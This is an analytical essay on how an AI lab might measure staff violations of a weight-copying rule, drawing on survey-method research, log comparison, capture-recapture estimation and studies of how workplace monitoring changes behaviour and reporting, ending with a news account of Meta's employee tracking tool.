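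Some of the best-known recent evidence on this approach concerns hidden AI use, though among students instead of employees. In *Underreporting of AI Use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers', and found a significant gap. KQED puts the gap at 30 points and notes that students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. If they do both, the true rate lies somewhere in the 30-point range between the two figures. Kale thinks students underreport because they are ashamed and don't want others to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work.

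In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says that some faculty threaten harsh consequences for AI use and that students get mixed messages. An AI lab whose staff half-understand a strict rule might see a similar gap. The earlier study of software piracy found no social desirability bias in answers about peers, which is some reason to trust those answers more. But very few people can see what a colleague copied at night, far fewer than can see that a friend has a pirated film.

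### Tests with known answers

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a vote that people had a reason to lie about and whose result was public. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. The researchers telephoned 2,655 people who, according to state records, had voted in that election, in 19 counties where 65.3% of voters had opposed the amendment.

When asked directly, only 30% said they had voted no, and almost 20% didn't know or refused to answer. Averaged across the counties and weighted for who replied, the direct question fell 24 points short of the official result and the list experiment fell 15 points short. The coin-toss version of randomised response overshot by only 4 points. In that version, 68.5% of those who answered said yes, so the estimated share who voted for the amendment is 2 × 0.685 − 1 = 37%, and 63% voted against.

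This is probably the best evidence for randomised response, but it's less clear why the method worked. People in this survey wanted to hide a vote against the amendment, but a "no" meant that the coin had landed tails and that they hadn't voted for it, so the method revealed what it should have hidden. Perhaps they didn't notice, or the coin reassured them anyway.

Confusion may also have brought the estimate closer to the truth. Before the main question, people practised on one that asked whether they had voted at all. Everyone should have said yes, but about 8% said no. Similar mistakes on the main question would have raised the estimated vote against the amendment. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that counties with more wrong practice answers didn't have higher estimates. Among those willing to report their practice toss, 65% said heads, when about half should have. If some had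 said "heads" without tossing, the estimate would be about 55%, still much closer to the truth than the estimate from the direct question. Only about 5% of the voters the researchers tried to reach took part, so those who answered may have voted differently from the rest.

Höglinger and Diekmann argue that matching a known total isn't enough, because false denials and false admissions can cancel out. Their test of the crosswise model on 1,685 members of a German online panel included two questions to which almost nobody could truthfully say yes: whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease, but the crosswise model gave estimates of 8% and 5%.

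The same thing happened with a question on whether people had the German university entrance qualification, which the researchers could check against earlier answers. The crosswise model wrongly classified 7% of people without the qualification as having it, but its total was almost right. If Höglinger and Diekmann had compared only the totals, they would have concluded that the method worked.

They couldn't trace the error to a single cause. Some people rushed through the instructions, and some of the harmless questions may not have produced yes answers as often as expected, but each explained only part of it. People who tick at random choose "same" half the time, so the formula counts them as a group in which half broke the rule. If 16% of people did this, the model would estimate 8% for something that nobody had done. At the invented lab, it would estimate about 16% instead of the true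 10%.

Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), checked individual answers instead of totals. They recruited 6,505 online workers in the US to play one of two dice games in which they could cheat to win $2. In one game the researchers could see who had cheated, and in the other they could estimate how many had cheated from the laws of chance. They then asked the players whether they had cheated, either directly or with one of three indirect methods. Forced response and a method that sends some people to an unrelated question did no better than asking directly. The crosswise model got more cheats to admit it, but it also counted more honest players as cheats, so it was no better overall.

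The workers were anonymous and had little to lose by confessing, so the experiment may understate how well indirect methods work for people who could be fired. Even so, it casts doubt on the common assumption that the method with the higher estimate of bad behaviour must be more accurate. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items and found an average difference of 4.88, presumably in percentage points. That is no bigger than the rate of false admissions Höglinger and Diekmann found, so careless answers could account for much of it. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, raise the same concern about list experiments.

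Indirect methods can also backfire. According to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence on social desirability bias, techniques for reducing the bias sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Staff who weren't worried about a question on copying weights might start to worry if the security team gives them a spinner to hide their answers.

### When the lost precision is worth it

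Asking people directly gives biased results if they lie. Indirect questions make the results noisier even if everyone tells the truth, so the choice between the two depends mostly on how many people reply.

If half of the invented lab's rule-breakers denied it on an ordinary anonymous form, the direct estimate from 180 replies would centre on 5% instead of 10%. Its typical error, counting both bias and chance, would be about 5.3 points. The spinner's would be 6.8 points even if everyone followed the instructions. With 180 replies, the spinner would be more accurate only if more than about two-thirds of rule-breakers lied on the direct form. With 3,000 replies, it would be more accurate once about one in six lied. Warner found the same pattern in his own calculations, where doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 sometimes made the randomised method more accurate than direct questioning.

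A lab with a few hundred staff should therefore usually ask directly and focus on making the survey anonymous. The spinner would be more attractive if several labs of that size asked the same question through an outside body. Ten labs with 180 replies each would have a combined standard error of about 2.2 points, though each lab would learn only the group's average rate.

Indirect questions may also be worth using when the lab can't credibly promise anonymity, for example because lawyers might later demand the raw forms. A yes from someone who used a spinner would then be weak evidence against them. Staff might answer such a survey when they would have ignored a direct one, and the protection benefits them even if the estimate is no better.

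Any lab that tries this should begin with a practice question that has a known answer, and should ask about one act that nobody could have committed, such as copying weights to a server the lab has never owned. An estimate well above zero for that act would show that people are answering carelessly. But in a survey of 180 people using Warner's spinner, the standard error of that estimate would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the lab would probably fail to detect a false-admission rate of 8%.

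## Where self-reports and logs disagree

Researchers can't tell from a survey alone which answers are wrong. They need a record of what people did to compare with what they said, and few studies of security behaviour have one.

*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compares six weeks of recorded behaviour from 122 people with their survey answers. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated the correlation between the records and the answers, which shows whether people who claimed to do more of something did more of it. Only a relatively small number of behaviours had a nonzero correlation, and most of these required the user to take a specific action regularly. People did not report several other important behaviours accurately. The researchers suggest that people almost never use a computer for the sake of security, so they don't notice much of their own behaviour.

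With 122 people, the usual statistical test can't distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.18 from zero, so some of the behaviours that failed may still be weakly related to the answers. Those that passed may be only loosely related to the answers, because passing only requires a correlation other than zero.

Copying model weights without approval is a specific, deliberate act, so it should be easier to report than, say, the number of risky websites someone visited. But a researcher who does it twice a quarter isn't doing it regularly, and the colleague with the misdirected backup script couldn't report his copy because he never knew about it.

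### Right total, wrong people

The correlation between answers and records shows whether a survey identifies the right people. As with the crosswise model, a survey can get the total right without identifying the right people. Suppose 30 of the invented lab's 300 staff broke the copying rule, all 300 reply to a survey, and the researchers know the truth about each person.

In one version of the survey, 15 of the 30 rule-breakers admit breaking the rule and nobody else does. The estimated prevalence is 5%, half the true figure, and the correlation between answers and behaviour is 0.69. In another version, the same 15 admit it and 15 people who followed the rule wrongly say they broke it. The estimated prevalence is now correct, at 10%, but the correlation falls to 0.44.

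Surveys may therefore still get group rates right, despite the low correlations in the 2017 study. The correlations are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn which kinds of people break a rule, since half of the admissions in the second version come from the wrong people. A manager who used those admissions to choose teams for extra support might choose badly.

### What people say about updates

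Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared answers with records at the group level. They chose software updates because the security company Symantec had records of when updates appeared on its customers' machines. They also needed the messages that had prompted people to update, so they searched online for images and asked IT staff at two universities for old screenshots. They found 11 messages, for Adobe Flash, Adobe Reader, Firefox and Opera.

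The researchers had records of 517,932 installations of those 11 updates and survey answers from 2,092 people. Each respondent saw one message and said either how soon they would install the update themselves or how soon they would advise a friend to do it.

The median respondent would tell a friend to update immediately but would take up to a week to do it themselves. In Symantec's customer records, the median installation came within a few weeks. Respondents evidently know the recommended behaviour, and they expect to update sooner than Symantec's customers did.

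Part of the gap may come from how the researchers matched answers to records. The survey asked how soon people would act after seeing the message, but the records measure time from the update's release. Redmiles and colleagues counted an installation within three days of release as updating on first sight. Someone who came back from holiday ten days after the release and updated at once would count as taking "a few weeks".

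The comparison also leaves out people who never updated, because the records cover only machines that eventually installed one of the 11 updates. The researchers therefore dropped the 202 respondents who said they wouldn't install the update. That was reasonable for a study of delay, but those respondents would have been the most interesting ones in a study of whether staff follow a rule.

The answers and the records also came from different people at different times. Symantec collected the records between 2009 and 2013, and the survey took place in 2018. Time probably doesn't explain the gap, because Redmiles and colleagues found only small and inconsistent changes in updating speed over the years of the records, and their respondents' general updating habits matched those in an older survey of 2,000 people. But because the answers and records came from different people, the study can show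 only that respondents as a group were too optimistic, not that any one of them exaggerated.

Surveys can also exaggerate causes. In both the survey and the records, people who usually updated quickly were quicker with the update in question. The odds ratio for this relationship, where 1 means no relationship, averaged 5.85 in the survey and 1.55 in the records. The survey correctly showed that habit matters but greatly overstated its effect, perhaps because people like to give consistent answers.

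The survey answers did not show two finer effects that appeared in the records. People installed a Reader update more slowly if the message mentioned a restart, and they installed Flash updates faster if the message mentioned only security and no new features. Respondents who gave a restart as their reason for not updating were no more likely than others to have seen a message that mentioned one. Removing people whose answers contradicted the message they had seen helped with a question about crashes, but not with these effects.

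Scenarios can mislead a lab if staff skim them. Whether it is acceptable to copy weights before getting approval might depend on one clause, such as "the approver will be back in an hour". If staff miss that clause, their answers will reflect their general attitude to the rule rather than what they would do in that situation.

Redmiles and colleagues think statisticians might eventually be able to weight survey answers to correct for the consistent errors, if other studies find the same pattern. But a lab shouldn't use a correction based on answers about software updates. People don't risk their jobs by postponing a Flash update, so their answers contain little of the concealment that a lab would most want to correct for.

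### Scales that try to predict behaviour

Some researchers use general questions about security habits to predict what people will do. The Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS) has 16 questions about securing devices, creating passwords, installing updates and watching out for risks. Egelman, Harbach and Peer tested it in three experiments in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?* (2016). People who scored high on awareness were better at recognising a phishing website, which imitates a real site to steal passwords. High scores on passwords, updates and securing devices were associated, respectively, with having passwords that were harder to crack, installing updates and using a lock screen on a phone.

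These results support the scale, but each compares one set of questions with one closely related behaviour. Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior* that the correlations were far from perfect, and that other studies have found security and privacy scales to be poor predictors. In one, scores on a different scale didn't predict who would adopt a password meter, a tool that rates password strength. In another, people who claimed strong concern for privacy were about as likely as anyone else to sell their medical records.

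Sawaya and colleagues suspected that the existing scales left out too much. They began with 374 pieces of security advice, narrowed these to 45 questions and, after a first round of answers, kept 20. They recruited 672 people who answered both the new scale and SeBIS and shared data from their web browsers. They used this data to work out whether people cleared their browsing history, whether they kept different activities in separate browsers or profiles, and whether their operating system was up to date.

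The new scale predicted all three behaviours better than SeBIS. Accuracy was measured by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who does something above a random person who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The new scale scored 6.17% to 8.53% higher than SeBIS, which would raise a score of 0.60, for example, to 0.64 or 0.65. This is a real improvement but leaves plenty of room for error. According to Sawaya and colleagues, earlier work on predicting who would run into malicious websites found that SeBIS scored about 20% lower than a model using people's recorded behaviour. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for behavioural records that a lab already has.

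The new scale's "not applicable" option is worth copying. People could choose it if a question didn't fit them or they didn't understand it, and counting those answers improved the predictions.

Even a good scale only ranks people by how likely they are to do something, so a lab can't use it to work out how many staff broke a rule last quarter.

Survey answers may also predict behaviour better at some times than at others. *Using Measures of Risk Perception to Predict Information Security Behavior* (Vance, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) asked people how risky they thought security threats were and recorded whether they ignored security warnings during a computer task. The answers predicted who would ignore the warnings only after the researchers staged a malware infection on the participants' own computers. A possible reason is that people had stopped noticing warnings that had never led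 to anything, whatever they thought about risk in general. A lab that surveys its staff just after a security scare may therefore get answers that match their behaviour unusually well, and its next survey may match less closely.

Recorded outcomes can also be a poor standard for judging other measures. A project report on the research website CPS-VO describes a study that tested people's ability to detect phishing and then looked at data from their home computers. The test scores didn't appear to be related to malware infections or visits to blacklisted sites. The test may have been bad, but infections also depend on luck and on which attackers target someone, so even a good test might predict them weakly.

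Most of the people in these studies were home users or members of online panels, not employees protecting research assets. Symantec's records came from the home versions of its products, and Sawaya and colleagues left out advice that applied only to people such as employees of technology companies. Lab staff know more about computers and handle model weights as part of their job, so they may notice and remember more of what they do. They also have much more to lose by admitting to workarounds. The studies don't show which of these differences matters more.

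### Why an answer and a log entry might not match

Suppose a lab's log shows that a researcher copied weights out of the research environment without a second approval, but she says on a confidential survey that she never did. There are at least five possible explanations, and the lab should respond to each differently.

She may have forgotten, as some NIST diary-keepers probably forgot the guard at the gate. The lab can test for forgetting by asking some staff about the last two weeks and others about the last 13. If memory were perfect, the second group would report about six and a half times as many copies per person. A much lower ratio would suggest that people forget older copies. With only 60 violations a quarter, however, the two-week group would have few to report, so the lab would need to repeat the test several times.

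When a log shows a file transfer that a person denies making, she may never have noticed it. A script or a default setting may have moved the file for her. In that case, a lab that uses the log to mark her answer as false would be accusing an honest person. Rewording the question won't reveal such cases, since she doesn't know about the transfer.

She may remember it and be hiding it. Social desirability bias and fear of punishment both make people more likely to hide workarounds. Comparing the results of a survey sent by the security team with those of the same survey sent by an outside university, as suggested earlier, could give some evidence of concealment, though the dice-game experiment showed that a higher figure isn't always more accurate.

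A respondent may mean something different by the words than the lab does, for instance by counting an approval that arrived the next morning. The lab can check this by asking a few people to describe their last transfer step by step, then applying the rule to their descriptions.

Finally, the log may be wrong. A colleague may have used her account, or the computers' clocks may disagree. Suppose her second approver agreed at 22:05 and she copied the file at 22:10. If the clock on the server that logged the copy was ten minutes slow, the log puts the copy at 22:00, before the approval, and a copy that followed the rule looks like a violation. Redmiles and colleagues had this problem with Symantec's records, so they removed machines that had supposedly installed an update a day or more before its release. That check can't detect a clock that runs fast, which would make the owner look slow to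 update.

The lab will also find people who describe a copy that isn't in the log. They may have the date wrong or be describing an approved copy. But few people invent a violation that could get them fired, so these reports are often good evidence that the log has a gap. The lab could miss that gap if it assumed the log was complete.

### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

A method called capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

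In the invented lab, 60 violations occur in the quarter, and the logs show 30 of them after reviewers have discarded the false alarms. The lab also asks staff to report unapproved copies in confidence to an outside body. Those reports cover 16 distinct violations, eight of which also appear in the logs.

estimated total = events in logs × events in reports ÷ events in both = 30 × 16 ÷ 8 = 60

The logs contain eight of the 16 reported events, so they seem to catch about half of all violations. If so, there were about 60 violations in total, since the logs contain 30. The two lists contain 38 different events (30 + 16 − 8), which leaves about 22 that are in neither.

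Like the test copies that the security team planted, the reports can be used to estimate the detection rate. Unlike the test copies, they describe real events that the team didn't choose, so they can include routes the team doesn't know about.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If 12 of the 16 reported events were in the logs, the estimate would be 30 × 16 ÷ 12 = 40, which is a third lower, even though the number of events in each source stayed the same.

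Chance alone can change the overlap considerably. Suppose the quarter were repeated with the same 60 violations, and 30 again appeared in the logs and 16 in the reports, independently of each other. The overlap would be between 5 and 11 about 96% of the time, giving estimates of the total between 44 and 96. If the overlap were zero, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. A lab could narrow the range by pooling several quarters, if its rules and logging hadn't changed.

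### When the two lists aren't independent

The formula assumes that an event is equally likely to appear in the reports whether or not it appears in the logs. This is a strong assumption, and the lab can't check it using the two lists alone.

An overlap of 12 could easily arise in a lab where the true total is still 60. Suppose 40 of the violations use an ordinary route, where the logs catch 30, and the other 20 use a route with no logging. If people chose the unlogged route to avoid attention, they probably won't report using it either, and all 16 reports would then concern the ordinary route. The logs contain three-quarters of the events on that route, so they will contain about 12 of the 16 reported. The resulting estimate of 40 is correct for the ordinary route but omits the 20 violations on the unlogged route.

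If people on both routes are instead equally willing to report, about 27% of the violations on each route reach the outside body, or roughly 11 from the ordinary route and five from the unlogged one. The logs contain about eight of the 11, and the estimate is 60 again. The method can therefore work even when the logs miss one route completely, as long as the reports don't have the same gap. The estimate depends most on whether people with something to hide will talk to the outside body.

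Dependence can also raise the estimate. Suppose the security team questions people soon after an alert, and most of them then see no reason to report the same copy again. If that cuts the overlap to four and there are still 16 reports, the estimate is 120, twice the true figure. The lab could avoid this by asking for reports before it follows up the alerts, though it wouldn't want to wait if an alert suggested a theft.

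The lab can sometimes reduce the problem by splitting events into groups. For example, a quarter might have 30 violations during office hours and 30 at night, when both logging and reporting are worse.

| | Logs | Reports | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 24 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Night | 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| All together | 30 | 15 | 9 | 50 |

Separate estimates add up to the correct total of 60, while the combined lists give 50. But the night estimate of 30 is based on a single match, and a second match would have halved it to 15. In the earlier example, splitting the events by route wouldn't have helped, because neither of the lab's lists included any events from the unlogged route.

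A third list, such as the random review of sessions described earlier, can reveal some of these errors because it finds violations without relying on alerts or on anyone's willingness to talk. Suppose the two lists overlap by 12 and the estimate is 40. The lists contain 34 different events, so if 40 is right, they should include 85% of the violations that the random review finds. If the true total is 60, they should include only 57%. If one quarter's review finds six violations, the lists should include about five of them in the first case and about three in the second, which is too small a difference to show which total is right. Like the logs, the review can't find copies that don't appear in any session record.

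### Matching events without naming people

Capture–recapture works only if the lab can tell which reports and log entries describe the same event. An anonymous yes or no on a survey gives too little detail to match them, so the lab needs a description of each event, and that description can identify the person who gave it.

Missed matches raise the estimate, and false matches lower it. If the matcher misses two of the eight true matches, perhaps because the employees misremembered the dates, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. Duplicates in either list also distort the estimate, so both lists should count sessions, as the lab does elsewhere.

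The easiest way to match reports to logs would be to give the reports to the security team, which has the logs. But each log entry includes an account name, so the team would learn who had made each matched report. Removing names from the reports wouldn't prevent this. Neither would replacing the details of each copy with a scrambled code, because the team could scramble its own log entries the same way and look for the same codes.

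It's safer for the outside body to do the matching. The security team sends it the 30 logged violations without account names, and staff send their reports to it directly. It compares the two lists and gives the lab only three numbers: 30, 16 and 8. It shouldn't say which log entries matched a report, since the security team could look up the accounts. It also shouldn't break the numbers down by small teams, where a single match could reveal who made the report. The outside body can then delete the descriptions.

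Staff still have to give enough detail for the matching to work. If they gave only the date, some reports would match unrelated violations. With 30 logged events spread at random over 65 working days, a reported event that isn't in the logs has about a 37% chance of falling on the same day as one that is. About three of the eight unlogged reports would match by accident, raising the apparent overlap to 11 and lowering the estimate to 44. If staff also named the model, and the lab had five models that people copied equally often, the chance would fall to about 9% and the estimate would be about 55. Asking for the hour as well would improve the matching further, but having to give that much detail may discourage some staff from reporting.

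## How monitoring changes staff behaviour and reporting

Capture–recapture, like most ways of counting workarounds, treats staff behaviour as fixed while the lab measures it. But people who learn that someone is reading the transfer logs may change what they do and what they admit. They may follow the rule only while someone watches (the observer effect), hold back questions and reports (the chilling effect), or continue the workaround somewhere the logs don't reach (displacement). They may also start to see the rule as the security team's business and feel less responsible for following it.

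Suppose the invented lab announces that it will review every transfer of model weights next quarter. The table starts from the figures in the capture–recapture example and shows the effect of each change on its own. The sizes of the changes are made up.

| What staff do after the announcement | Violations | In the logs | In confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 60 | 30 | 16 |
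| Stop half of the violations | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Move half of them to a route with no logging | 60 | 15 | 16 |
| Report half as often | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| Take less care, and break the rule a fifth more often | 72 | 36 | 19 |

The logs contain 15 violations whether staff have stopped half of their violations or hidden half. A security manager would probably announce a 50% improvement in either case, but if staff are hiding violations, the lab is worse off than before because 30 copies a quarter now take a route that nobody can see.

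The confidential reports can show whether staff stopped the violations or moved them to a hidden route. If staff stopped half of the violations, about four of the eight reported copies would also be in the logs. With 15 copies in the logs, capture–recapture would give 15 × 8 ÷ 4 = 30. If staff moved half, about four of the 16 reported copies would be in the logs, and the estimate would be 15 × 16 ÷ 4 = 60. But this works only if people on the hidden route still report. If they don't, the lab gets eight reports with four matches, the same result as if half of the violations had stopped.

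### Hand-washing with and without an auditor

Some of the most direct measurements of the observer effect come from hospitals. Auditors on a ward record whether staff clean their hands when they should. Electronic dispensers count every use, so researchers can compare dispenser use with and without an auditor present.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) covers eight months in two units of a teaching hospital. (The Hawthorne effect is another name for the observer effect.) A location system recorded each use of soap or hand rub and tracked the auditors. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight during the same periods and 1.07 for the visible ones the week before. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived the rate was 1.50, so the auditors weren't simply choosing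 busy corridors. Inside patient rooms the rate didn't change significantly, probably because an auditor in the hallway can't see much of what happens there.

*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) found about two and a half times as much hand cleaning on two transplant wards in the room nearest the auditor. The increase was smaller further away and was gone within an hour of the auditor leaving.

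Dispenser counts and auditors' notes measure different things, so a gap between them could come from the instruments. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports both measures from a São Paulo intensive care unit. Over the same periods, auditors recorded 64.7% compliance and the electronic system recorded 70.6%. When no auditor was present, the electronic system recorded 40.3%. Because the two instruments roughly agreed, most of the drop is probably real, though the 40.3% also covers nights, when habits may differ.

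*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open with covert observers at a hospital in Taiwan. Hand hygiene compliance was 78% under open observation and 55% under covert observation, so the open observers recorded staff skipping 22% of occasions when the true figure was nearer 45%. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. An open audit would therefore have overstated nurses' compliance by 19 points more than physicians', and a hospital that used it to decide who needed training could have picked the wrong group.

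It would be convenient to measure this inflation once and correct every later audit for it. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) tried such a correction in a German intensive care unit in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring*. A student openly observed staff in ten sessions and recorded 70% adherence to hand antisepsis. The researchers then used dispenser counts from days without observers to estimate that true adherence was about 53%.

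The correction may be too small. It reduced the 70% by 24%, but the reported averages fell by a third, from 3.9 uses per patient per hour on observed days to 2.6 on other days. Reducing 70% by a third gives 47%. Both corrections also assume that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands on observed days as on other days.

The inflation also depends on who is observing. When a well-known hygiene specialist audited the same unit in earlier years, adherence was between 80% and 85%. So a lab can't apply a hospital's correction to its own data, and it may not even be able to reuse its own earlier correction if the head of security does the next review instead of a junior analyst.

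Hospitals that try to hide their auditors don't succeed for long. In an interview study, *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control worker described a nurse leaving her station to warn colleagues: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands". At another hospital, staff took about a month to identify the students working as auditors. At a lab, word that the security team is checking transfers this week would probably spread faster.

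A hospital auditor who observes staff in person can't see how they behaved before the audit, but a lab can check its existing transfer logs, which show what staff did before a review was announced. The lab can count violations in the three months before the announcement and compare them with the three months afterwards. If the number falls and then climbs back as people lose interest, the earlier count is the better guide to normal practice. This requires the lab to keep its raw records long enough, and to have told staff in general terms that it logs transfers.

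### Moving out of sight

There is less evidence on displacement, because a practice that has moved out of sight is hard to count. The clearest example is web browsing at work. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) note in their meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, that employers once monitored office computers partly to stop it. Smartphones made that less useful, because employees could browse on their own devices without using the employer's network. An employer who looked only at its network logs could have concluded that staff had stopped browsing. The fall in overrides at the Porto hospital may also have been displacement, if staff were getting the reports from somewhere with less monitoring.

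Displacement is more likely when the monitored route is easy to avoid. A researcher can't run a large model on her phone, but she could debug part of it on an older machine that doesn't report to the central log. A lab can look for displacement by comparing logged transfers with the work that needs them. Suppose the interpretability team ran 40 experiments last quarter that required a copy outside the research environment, and the log shows 40 copies. If the team runs 40 similar experiments this quarter and the log shows 25 copies, the team either ran the other 15 without a copy or made copies that weren't logged. The lab can ask the team how it ran them, preferably before treating the drop as an improvement.

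### Do monitored people break more rules?

Monitoring may also make people behave worse where the employer can see them. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) describe two studies of this in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, an article for managers. In the first, they surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

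The survey can't show that monitoring caused any of this, since employers with a theft problem have more reason to install cameras. Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which another 200 employees completed a series of tasks. They told half the employees that they would be under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The half who were told about the surveillance cheated more.

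Thiel and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. A lab researcher might similarly reason that if a copy were dangerous, the alert would have stopped it. Monitored participants cheated less when the researchers treated them respectfully and paid the promised cash reward.

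The article gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether cheating rose by a tenth or doubled. It also doesn't report whether participants thought the surveillance would catch them. If they had found a way to cheat that the surveillance didn't seem to cover, the result partly reflects displacement. Participants were also doing set tasks for strangers and had little to lose compared with people at work.

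Across 11 samples with 2,815 people, Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 (95% range 0.02 to 0.16) between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, which includes wasting work time online and breaking workplace norms. The correlation is small, but it would matter for a behaviour that few people engage in. If half of a lab's staff worked under monitoring and 10% of all staff broke a rule, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 12.7% of monitored staff broke it, compared with 7.3% of the others.

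Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the true values follow a bell curve around the average of 0.09, monitoring is associated with *less* rule-breaking in almost 30% of settings. A lab can't tell from the average which kind of setting it is. The researchers couldn't tell either, because they had too few samples on rule-breaking to compare workplaces with laboratories or one purpose of monitoring with another.

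In all 11 samples, the rule-breaking figures came from employees or their co-workers, not from records. People may be more willing to admit violations they know their employer has recorded, so monitoring could increase admissions without increasing violations. The meta-analysis also includes a 2021 paper by Thiel's team, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

Siegel and colleagues left out the hand-washing studies because cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined act, whereas most work has many parts. Getting a second approval before copying weights is a single, well-defined act too. The hand-washing results from hospitals, where people followed the rule more while someone watched, may therefore be closer to the lab's problem than the pooled results are. The pooled results are a better guide to what would happen if the lab recorded everything its staff did all day.

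Siegel and colleagues found that this broader kind of monitoring had no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01) and was associated with slightly more stress (0.11). *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and likewise found more stress and no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The two meta-analyses probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

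Laboratory studies may also miss the harms of monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found no relationship between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. Years of surveillance might wear people down in a way that five minutes during an experiment is unlikely to.

### What staff stop saying

A chilling effect is harder to measure than rule-breaking because it consists of things people don't do. Suppose the colleague with the misdirected backup script notices his mistake a week later. If he thinks reporting it will lead the security team to read everything else he did that month, he may quietly delete the copy instead. The lab then doesn't learn that the script's default destination has changed, and the next person makes the same mistake.

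None of the experiments or meta-analyses above measured whether monitored staff report fewer problems. If they do, one likely cause is that they don't know what their employer can see. *My Privacy for their Security* (Stegman, 2022) surveyed 258 people whose employers require security software on their work or personal devices, and interviewed 22. This software can record a user's location, the applications they use and the websites they visit. Participants understood why security required some data collection, but said employers hadn't explained what the software collected or who could see it. Stegman found that this lack of explanation eroded their trust in both the software and the employer.

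Some people who don't know what a system records will assume it records everything. An employee might avoid searching the internal wiki for "copy weights without approval" even if she only wants to know whether the rule allows it. Stegman tested designs for a privacy notice and an on-screen indicator that shows when the software is collecting data. A lab could go further and publish the fields in its transfer log, with the job titles of the people who can read the log.

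Notices appear to improve staff attitudes. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) concluded in an earlier version of their meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, that employers who monitor more openly and less invasively can expect more positive attitudes. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. But staff who accept a system may still not be frank with the people who run it.

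Staff may mind less if software monitors them. In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that people accept tracking by algorithms more readily than tracking by humans, because they worry less about negative judgment and so feel more autonomous. A lab could have software compare transfers with approvals and show a person only the mismatches. The lab would have to tell staff that a person reads these alerts, since the false alarm rates described earlier mean that many of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong.

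A lab can watch for a chilling effect by counting the questions and mistake reports its security team receives. A drop from 40 questions last quarter to 20 this quarter is unlikely to be chance, but a clearer guide to the rule might have answered the other 20 in advance. Asking a few teams whether they had held back questions would help show whether the drop came from the guide or a chilling effect.

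Most of these findings come from somewhere other than the situation a lab cares about.

| Finding | Where it comes from | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Staff clean their hands more near an auditor | Hospital wards | Recorded or observed behaviour |
| People who expect surveillance cheat more | Set tasks in an experiment | Cheating on the tasks |
| Monitored employees break more workplace rules | Surveys of employees | What they or co-workers reported |
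| People prefer tracking by algorithms | Experiments | Willingness to accept tracking |
| Unexplained security software erodes trust | Survey and interviews with users | Attitudes |

Only the hospital studies recorded what people did in their own jobs. Stegman's is the only study about security, and its findings are about trust, not whether anyone followed a rule. All of these studies provide only evidence by analogy about whether monitoring makes staff more or less likely to copy model weights without approval.

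### Meta's keystroke recorder

In April 2026 the AI developer Meta began installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on the work laptops of its US employees. Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US* reports that the tool records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots in selected applications, including email and a programming tool. Meta said the purpose was to train AI systems to use computers as people do. When employees asked about opting out, the chief technology officer said they couldn't on company laptops.

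In May, Meta employees left flyers in meeting rooms and on toilet paper dispensers asking colleagues to sign a petition, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* (2026). The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). By then, Meta had told staff they could pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, thought it unlikely that the company would grant every exemption request.

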